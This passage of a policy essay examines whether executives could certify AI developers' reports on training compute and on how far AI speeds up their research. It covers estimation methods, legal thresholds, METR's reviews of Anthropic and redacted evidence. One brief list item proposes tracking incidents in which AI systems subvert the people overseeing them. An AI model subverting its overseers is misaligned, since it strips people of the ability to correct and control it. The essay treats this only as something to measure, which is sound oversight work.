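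The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The bill forbids verifiers to lie in their reports but sets no fine for it, so the main sanction would be the loss of the licence. Without some protection, few firms might be willing to assess a technology that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But the partner who signs the verifier's unqualified certification would have less to fear from the courts than a financial auditor does.

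The regulators are small so far. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and developers can now register with the Department of Financial Services (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

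Investor lawsuits are the hardest support to replace. Shareholders sue when bad news lowers their share price, which gives them a reason to look for false statements about profit. A false statement about safety might endanger the public for years without costing shareholders anything. The California and New York laws give the people at risk no equivalent right to sue over the statement.

| What supports a signature on company accounts | The counterpart for AI reports |
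|---|---|
| Accounting standards | No agreed standards. Developers write their own frameworks; the FRONTIER Act would set minimum requirements for them |
| An outside auditor | Not required in California or New York. Six companies have promised to hire one by 31 December 2026; the FRONTIER Act would require one every year |
| An overseer of auditors (the PCAOB) | None. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers, but not compliance auditors |
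| A regulator (the SEC) | State attorneys general, a new office in New York and the European Commission; the SEC only where a developer reports to investors |
| Investor suits | Available only where a false statement misleads investors; no equivalent for the public under the California or New York laws |

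## Certifying compute figures

An officer could certify how many chips a company has about as safely as a finance chief certifies its equipment, because both can be counted. The training compute of a single model is more like profit, because the figure depends on rules about what to include. Accountants have agreed on such rules, but AI developers have not.

### Three figures and the records behind them

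A law could ask an executive to certify any of these figures:

- the total computing capacity the company owns or rents,
- the training compute of a named model, or
- the share of its capacity that the company spends on its own research.

Capacity is the easiest compute figure to certify. The company has invoices, bills from cloud providers and an inventory of its chips by serial number, and its finance department needs most of these records for the accounts. Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed, regardless of how the chips were used. The officer would still need a few definitions, such as whether capacity includes chips the company has leased to someone else.

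Outsiders can check much of this. A cloud provider has its own record of what it billed. Electricity bills help too. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 50,000 chips draw about 70 megawatts. A bill consistent with that load would confirm that a lot of chips were running, though not what they were computing.

A company can still fake an inventory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling chips to China. They are accused of showing inspectors replica servers that did not work, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the ones they had shipped. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers and test that the equipment runs. Similar checks might have shown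 HealthSouth's auditors that some of the company's reported property and equipment did not exist.

The main records of a model's training compute are job logs, which list the chips each job used and for how long. These logs can have gaps. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026), a small project on software that reads diagrams of molecules, describes roughly 25 training runs. The surviving logs cover 318 hours, but the researchers estimated the true total at 370 to 410 hours because they had not timed some early runs. They also did not report how efficiently the chips had worked, because that required a verified chip count for every run. A frontier developer has much more reason to keep good logs of its main training runs. I would expect gaps in the logs of its researchers' abandoned experiments, or at least think any auditor should check those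 first.

The share of compute used for research is the hardest figure to certify, because someone has to label each job. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre to run models for customers and 20% for training, when it is using the whole site for one large training run. The log would correctly show that the chips were busy even though the label was false. Honest engineers could also disagree about whether training the company's next product counts as research or production, and their choice could change the reported share a lot.

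### Two estimates for the same run

Developers usually estimate training compute in one of two ways. The first uses the size of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words the model learns from. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses the same convention, counting two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to learn from one.

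Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The second method uses the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, by the share of that speed they achieved (their utilisation) and by the length of the run in seconds. If the developer used 50,000 chips with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 60 days, the result is:

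50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

The estimates differ by only about 15%, but they fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. Two honest officers could therefore certify opposite conclusions about whether the model exceeded the threshold.

The gap arises partly because the first method counts the operations that training requires in theory, while the second counts those the chips performed. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and then calculate them again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that because of this, a run declared at 10^25 operations might have taken 1.5 × 10^25. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, measured about 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of six, mainly for the same reason. *Hugging Carbon*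 (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions from training, puts the usual range at five to eight.

The hardware method has its own weak point, which is utilisation. Chips fail and runs restart, so utilisation varies from day to day, and the officer has to choose an average. A small change is enough to move the invented run across the threshold:

| Method | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
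| Model size, with a multiplier of 6 | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Model size, with the 8.32 measured in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.25 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Hardware, at 40% utilisation | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Hardware, at 38% utilisation | 9.8 × 10^25 | No |

Engineers also often calculate utilisation by dividing the model-size estimate by the most computation the chips could have done. For this run that gives about 35%. Putting 35% into the hardware formula returns the model-size estimate, so an auditor would learn nothing from seeing the two figures agree.

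Compute is harder to estimate for some models than for this one. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so counting all of them would overstate the compute, perhaps many times over. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for such designs and the need for standard methods.

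The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in its guidelines on the AI Act. Developers must record how they made the estimate, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. An officer could fairly comfortably certify a figure on those terms, and either estimate for the invented run would probably pass. The choice of method also matters less in Europe for a run this large, because both estimates are about nine or ten times the 10^25 operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

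A margin of error doesn't help much near a threshold, though. An estimate of 9 × 10^25, give or take 30 per cent, ranges from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26, so the officer still couldn't say whether the model was above the American threshold.

### What belongs in the count

Even with an agreed formula, the officer has to know which work counts towards the model. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting nearly everything a developer spends on developing a model, including work that the final model did not strictly need. They worry that developers will move work into exempt categories.

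Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues point out that V3 had learned from another DeepSeek model, R1, whose training cost was left out of the figure. The $6 million could be accurate for what it covered and still be very misleading about what it took to build V3.

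Whether to count failed and abandoned runs is more contentious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended in 2024 that developers leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues call this a loophole, since a developer that trains five versions and keeps the best has used the other four to choose it. But the narrower count may give a better idea of what the model can do, because repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't make a model more capable. An officer can also certify a narrow count more confidently, because it depends on the logs of the main run and not on hundreds of experiments that may have influenced the model. Casper and colleagues accept that it will always be unclear whether some basic research should count.

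It is probably best for developers to report the compute for the final model separately from the compute for the rest of the project. A regulator could then apply its threshold to either figure, and a gap in the logs of minor experiments would not cast doubt on the figure for the final model.

Reinforcement learning can also decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. In this stage the model attempts problems, and the developer trains it on the results. Suppose the developer of the invented model has it generate 10 trillion tokens of attempts, then trains it on the best trillion:

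- Generating the attempts takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 operations.
- Training on the best ones takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24 operations.

Adding only the training compute to the original 9 × 10^25 gives 9.3 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold. Adding the attempts as well gives 1.03 × 10^26, which is above it. *Reuse your FLOPs* counts the rejected attempts, which seems right because the developer could not have found the good ones without them.

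Legislation settles some of these questions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification toward the 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 has very similar wording. A court would probably read "computing for" reinforcement learning to include the rejected attempts, but the FRONTIER Act does not specify this.

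The bill's definition also does not mention synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. The EU's count includes it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer that relied heavily on synthetic data could therefore correctly report two quite different figures for the same model under the bill and the EU guidelines.

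If a developer uses the same synthetic data to train four models, a rule also has to specify whether each model's figure includes all the compute used to generate the data or a quarter of it. A similar question arises when several projects share a cluster. Manufacturers likewise have to divide a factory's fixed costs among its products, but they have accounting standards to follow.

Casper and colleagues would allow a few exemptions. Developers would not have to count free resources that others had released openly. They could also leave out work done purely to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse images from the training data, so that the rule did not discourage it. This second exemption seems likely to cause trouble, because training a model to refuse criminal requests may also make it better at following instructions in general, and a developer just above a threshold would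 have a strong incentive to describe as much work as possible as safety. The proposed safeguard is an itemised report justifying each exemption, which an auditor could check. The FRONTIER Act bill avoids the problem because its count has no such exemption.

An itemised report could also grade the evidence for each figure. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a collection of data on how AI performance grows with scale, distinguishes between figures reported by the original source, figures derived with a formula, rough proxies and missing figures. In one dataset, a column labelled as the number of operations turned out to contain the number of parameters. An officer who signed for that column "based on my knowledge" would have been honest but wrong, and checking where each number came from would have revealed the error.

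### Checking what the chips were doing

Since capacity is easier to verify than use, an auditor can start with the total and ask the developer to account for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this as compute accounting. The auditor works out how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have needed and compares this with the chip-hours available:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

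The hypothetical run had 50,000 chips for 60 days, or 72 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the declared 9 × 10^25 operations would take 62.5 million chip-hours, leaving 9.5 million unexplained. The developer may have spent those hours on repeated calculations and restarts. It could also have used them to train a second model with about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

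The answer again depends heavily on utilisation. If the auditor assumed 35%, almost all of the hours would be explained, but at 50%, 22 million would be left over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends assuming a high figure, so that a developer can't hide a run by claiming that its chips were inefficient. A developer whose chips really were inefficient would then have to prove it with its logs.

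This check would not catch a developer that accounted for every hour but described one large run as several small ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each chip to keep a running total of the operations behind every intermediate result and pass it on as a "receipt". The total would follow the model from one job to the next, however the developer labeled them. If developers installed such processors, an officer could certify a measured figure instead of an estimate. For now, officers would have to rely on logs that the developer's own staff can edit.

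### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The US government came close to requiring regular reports on large training runs. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, published a proposed rule under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A company would have had to email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, either of these:

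- a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or
- the acquisition of a computing cluster with a maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal connections.

The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training activities, security and safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. That is an average of at least 330 hours per company, compared with the SEC's estimate of about 25 for its order of June 2002. LawAI, a legal research group, noted that earlier surveys of this kind had each examined an industry at a single point in time, whereas this one could have continued indefinitely.

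The proposal would have counted fine-tuning as part of training, and a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one operation would have halved its figure. But the bureau did not choose between the model-size and hardware methods of estimating compute, so the developer of the invented model would not have known whether to report its run.

The cluster test was much clearer because its result doesn't depend on the utilisation assumed. The invented developer's 50,000 chips have a combined maximum speed of 5 × 10^19 operations per second, half the threshold.

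The proposed rule did not require an executive to certify anything. The closest requirement was an "affirmation" that a company had nothing to report, which the company would have had to email for seven quarters after its last notification. The bureau could have gone further, because it would have decided the form of the answers. It also had the authority of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government take sworn testimony and administer oaths when it collects information from industry. The SEC relied on a similar power for its order of June 2002.

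The proposal seems to have lapsed without taking effect. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but that September the regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). ST&R's 2026 summary, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, doesn't include it among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. That summary covers only rules affecting international trade, so the department may not have formally withdrawn the proposal.

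### What an officer could certify now

An officer at a well-run developer could sign statements like these today:

- On the last day of the quarter, the company owned or rented the listed number of each type of chip.
- The main training run for this model used the stated number of chip-hours, according to the job logs.
- Six times the model's active parameters times its training tokens equals the stated figure.
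- The company keeps complete logs of its large runs and compares them with its chip inventory and cloud bills every quarter.

If a company writes the formula next to its compute figure, the figure can be shown to be false, which matters for enforcing the certification. The cash-flow measure in Brian Block's case had no official definition either, but prosecutors could still prove it false. The company should also have to disclose any change of formula, or it could switch methods whenever a model came close to a threshold.

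The statement about logs may be the most valuable of the four because, as with the controls statements in section 302, the officer would know whether the company had done the work. Managers could support it with specific sub-certifications, for example that their team had not labelled any training jobs as customer service.

Other statements need a counting standard first. An officer can't usefully certify the total compute used to produce a model until someone decides how to treat failed runs, distillation and shared data. Certifying the share of compute used for research requires an agreed definition of research. That share would matter more if Congress adopted *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group ARI under which developers would report the share devoted to autonomous research. Without these definitions, an officer who signed either figure would mostly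 be certifying the company's choice of method, and one who had picked the most flattering method would be very hard to punish.

Whether an officer can certify that a model has crossed 10^26 operations depends on how close it is to that threshold. An officer can already certify that a run was above the line if every reasonable method puts it at three times the threshold. For a run like the invented one, lawmakers could require the developer to report both estimates and treat the model as covered if either exceeds the threshold, without waiting for a full standard. A few developers would face obligations that they might have avoided with a perfect count, but their officers would no longer have a reason to prefer the lower number.

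## Certifying how far AI speeds up a developer's research

An AI developer can count the operations in a training run, even if people disagree about which ones to include, but it can only estimate how much AI has sped up its research. The estimate compares the research the company did with the research it would have done without AI, and an executive who certified the figure would be vouching for that comparison. In 2026, one team of outside evaluators used a company's benchmark scores to make such estimates, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the scores.

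### Why the same facts give several figures

Suppose coding makes up 40% of the work in a research project, and AI doubles the speed of coding but helps with nothing else. The project now takes 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8 times as long as before:

total speed-up = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 1.25

The company could correctly report either that AI makes its coding twice as fast or that AI makes its research 1.25 times as fast. If AI made coding 12 times as fast, research would be only 1.58 times as fast. Even instant coding would make research only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would take just as long.

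The answer also depends on when someone measured coding's share of the work. After AI has halved the coding time, coding takes up only a quarter of the shorter project. An analyst who put that 25% into the same formula would get 1.14 instead of 1.25.

The formula assumes that researchers do the same project with and without AI, but often they don't. In Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a researcher at Anthropic recalls that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days. With AI, they try far more ideas. Most of those extra experiments would not have happened without AI, so there is no slower version to compare them with. If researchers learned something from only a few of them, counting them all as research would exaggerate the speed-up.

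### Surveys and trials

The easiest way to measure the speed-up is to ask the staff. An early Anthropic survey of heavy users gave a median speed-up of 2 and a mean of more than 3, according to a post quoted in *wunan's shortform*. A company that wanted the higher figure could report the mean. Brinsa reports that by October 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 on average in informal emoji polls.

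In February 2026 Anthropic cited an earlier survey as evidence that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, replied (METR, 2026) that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer choices. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, some of which had appeared since the model's release.

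METR is cautious about surveys partly because of its own research. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the result was a surprise, and a reason to be less confident in their current feeling that AI makes them faster.

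The slowdown does not appear in newer data that METR published in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The models have also improved since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are increasing fast and becoming harder to measure.

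The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because a staff poll in 2026 relies on the same kind of impression. Their estimates were off by almost 40 percentage points, in the direction that would make an AI company look better.

A trial is the only one of these methods that involves directly observing work without AI, but it measures tasks rather than a company's research. A developer could withhold AI from a few randomly chosen teams for a month, but it would lose some research, and those teams would still benefit from data, tools and ideas that AI had helped other teams produce.

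### AI's share of the work

An officer could certify AI's share of new code fairly safely, because the company's software records can show who or what wrote each change. Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its main products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But that share is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research, because an engineer may take as long to check the AI's code as they would have taken to write it, or the AI may be writing code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

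Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer the research speed-up from the total amount of code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Then total code can at most double, however fast coding becomes. If it has more than doubled, either AI has sped up the other work too, or the additional code needs less thought and is probably worth less. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling. A similar objection came up in the discussion of his post, that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

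Counting the share of research tasks done by AI has a similar weakness, because some tasks matter much more than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as much weaker at choosing goals than at running an experiment that someone has already specified. If people chose all of a company's experiments, an AI that ran 90% of them could still be doing much less than 90% of the research.

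### Progress on benchmarks

Researchers can also ignore how the work is done and measure how fast the models improve. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. Analysts compare how fast the number has risen before and after a chosen date:

acceleration = points gained per year since the date ÷ points gained per year before it

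If Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, the acceleration would be 1.9.

This method doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, but it can't identify the cause. More chips, more staff or better data would also raise the score faster. A combined trend can speed up when none of its parts do. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total.

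Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and their results can differ greatly from those of a test of research ability. Anthropic has an unreleased model for internal use that it calls Model 2. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead of an earlier model, Mythos 5, on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

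A figure of 12 from the staff and one of about 2 from the benchmarks could both be roughly right. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, shows how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each accounts for half of normal progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers have to find better methods 3 times as fast to double the total:

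0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and computing power matter equally, then under a standard economic model, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of about 4 to 9, then raises it to perhaps 10 because good ideas get harder to find. She stresses that this is very uncertain. A different assumption about how much labour matters would change the answer a lot, so the agreement with the staff's 12 may be partly luck.

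### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic has committed itself to watching for one particular kind of acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, contains a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which its models improve. Anthropic put the current version into force on 8 July 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the test:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year. The policy distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity.
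- The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- It must seem likely that acceleration would increase further if the trend continued.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It still rated the risk from automated research as low but, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was less confident than before because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

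METR also saw a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

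The disagreement was narrow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR complained mainly about what the public could learn from the report. A reader of the public version would not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

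### METR's November assessment

METR's staff studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table lists this estimate with others from the same period.

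| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 | Staff's average opinion of how much AI sped up their own work in October |
| About 10 | The speed-up of researchers that Cotra inferred from a doubling of progress |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement of the pace of progress; it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| 1.9 | The rise in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
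| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same rise under other reasonable ways of analysing the scores |
| 1.4 | The same comparison with other developers' models included |

AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary is fair, but it leaves out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Summaries of a certified figure would probably leave out its qualifications too.

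METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making progress 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. An officer asked to certify the effect of AI would therefore have to give a figure of about 1.67, rather than the 2 that measures the total change in pace. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

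The measured increase also depends on the starting point. METR warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. If the company's fastest earlier stretch was 1.25 times its average pace, twice the average would be only 1.6 times the fastest stretch, well short of the policy's threshold.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because much of the evidence is secret. METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding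 up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Any officer could safely certify a statement that vague, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it.

Secret evidence is not a problem in itself, since investors don't see a financial auditor's working papers either. But the PCAOB can inspect those papers, and nobody has that power over METR's. METR also had less independence than its title suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic alone decided what to redact. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other research. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

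An earlier METR evaluation relied even more on the company. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved it. An easy improvement would be for METR to ask Anthropic's managers to sign for the information they supply, as financial auditors ask their clients' managers to do.

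### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic rewrote its warning to investors about acceleration twice in about two weeks. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 9 November Anthropic published a document stating that it did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the doubling in its current models.

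Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because Anthropic was telling investors about the expected course of its research, while the document on Mythos 5.2 assessed only that model. There is also good reason to let a company act on expectations, since benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them and a company that waited for proof would act too late.

But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than an observation. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not describe publicly. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. Based on METR's report and the wording of the policy, Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold, even leaving forecasts aside.

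### What could an officer have signed?

No law required anyone to certify the August report, and section 302 covers only periodic reports. But suppose that section 302's wording had applied to it, and that the officer who signed had read both the public and private versions.

The officer could probably have certified that the public statement was not untrue, because Anthropic's central estimate was below 2 and the officer only had to vouch for the statement as far as he or she knew. Omissions are harder, because section 302 also covers material facts whose absence makes a report misleading. The company privately thought it plausible that the speedup had exceeded the threshold of a factor of 2. A careful lawyer would not have wanted a client to certify "not yet by a factor of 2" without disclosing that possibility.

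The officer could much more safely have signed a fuller statement that the central estimate is just below 2, that this estimate is more likely too high than too low, and that the true figure may plausibly be above 2. This would have revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. So the best argument for certification in this case is that it might have made the public version more like the private one.

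Certification would have constrained the number itself much less. METR found that most of the alternative analyses behind its range of 1.1 to 2.9 fitted the data about equally well. An officer could have certified almost any figure in that range by choosing a suitable analysis, and nobody could have proved it false. The highest figure in the range is more than two and a half times the lowest, whereas the two methods of estimating compute in the earlier example gave results that differed by about 15%.

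In November, the officer could have truthfully certified that Anthropic had decided it met the threshold and that it expected the acceleration. Those statements would be false only if the company had made no such decision or its own forecasts contradicted that expectation. An investigator could check both statements against internal documents, but the public could not learn from either whether the forecasts were any good.

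Section 302's statements about controls would have been the most demanding. Certifying officers have to publish a conclusion about whether their disclosure controls work, and Anthropic admitted to investors that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration until after it happened. After that admission, the officers would have needed to explain either what had changed or why the procedures were still adequate. They might have had a good explanation, since a company can't be expected to report a trend that nobody could yet have detected, but they would have had to distinguish what staff couldn't have known from what they knew and didn't pass on.

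### What developers could report instead

Some researchers have looked for figures that a company can count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes tracking, among other things:

- the capital share of research spending, which is the part that goes on things like computing power instead of people,
- how researchers divide their time between different kinds of work, and
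- incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them.

An officer could certify the capital share of research spending from the company's accounts. If a developer spends $600 million on computing for research and $400 million on researchers, the capital share is 60%. A rise to 80% would suggest that AI was taking over work from people, although higher chip prices would also raise the share. Records of how researchers divide their time would supply the 40% in the coding example. With such records from before and after researchers adopted an AI tool, an auditor could at least check whether a claimed speed-up was arithmetically possible.

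None of these figures measures research acceleration, and the paper recommends using several because each captures only part of automation and its effects. It suggests that companies and outside organisations start tracking them, with government support. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants developers to report the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research, which would be another figure to track once someone had defined it.

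Governments could also get the sensitive evidence without publishing it. In California, large developers could include the full evidence on acceleration in the summaries of internal risks that they already send to the state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. A subpoena would be quicker than a new law, but it would produce one set of documents about one company, and acceleration can change a lot in a few months.

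### Certifying a number or a method

A certified number is attractive mainly because a law can use it. A regulator can require extra safeguards once research acceleration passes 2, but can't easily attach a duty to a 30-page description of methods. A single number would also let outsiders compare developers and track changes over time.

Developers' figures for how far AI speeds up their research are comparable only if everyone calculates them in the same way, and there is no agreed method. If a law fixed a formula now, such as the rise in a particular benchmark index, developers would have a reason to train for that index or neglect it, depending on whether they wanted a high or low figure. The benchmarks would also need replacing as models reached the maximum scores, and each replacement would disrupt the trend.

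It would be better for now to have an officer certify the inputs, the method and the range. At Anthropic, the officer might have signed statements like these:

- The survey went to the stated number of people, in the stated words, and the report counts missing answers as missing.
- The benchmark analysis includes every model that staff used internally, with the date on which most of them first had access to it.
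- The report gives the results of every analysis the company ran, and explains any change of method or threshold since the last report.
- The stated range covers the estimates that the company's own researchers consider plausible.
- The outside evaluator received everything it asked for, apart from the items listed.

Each statement is about something the company did, so an investigator could show that it was false. The first would have revealed the missing answer in the February survey. The second matters because of unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the internal models rule this out. The third would cover changes like the one Anthropic made to its threshold for automated research between its two risk reports of 2026.

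A company could honestly certify a poor method. A regulator could limit this by requiring a minimum set of analyses, including one with other developers' models and one that starts from the company's fastest earlier period. It could also require companies to file their forecasts confidentially and report a year later how accurate they were. If an executive certified that the company expected a doubling, the regulator could then compare that forecast with the reported result, even if the public never saw the details.

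A more serious objection is that certification would make reports vaguer or more heavily redacted, since "significantly faster" is safer to sign than "1.97 times". Anthropic published "not yet by a factor of 2" and redacted most of METR's best evidence when nobody had to sign anything, so the incentive to be vague is already strong. Liability would strengthen it, and executives could cite commercial secrecy as a respectable reason to remove whatever made them nervous.

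The secrecy can also be justified. If the details would help other companies speed up their research, publishing them could cause the acceleration that the reports are supposed to warn about.

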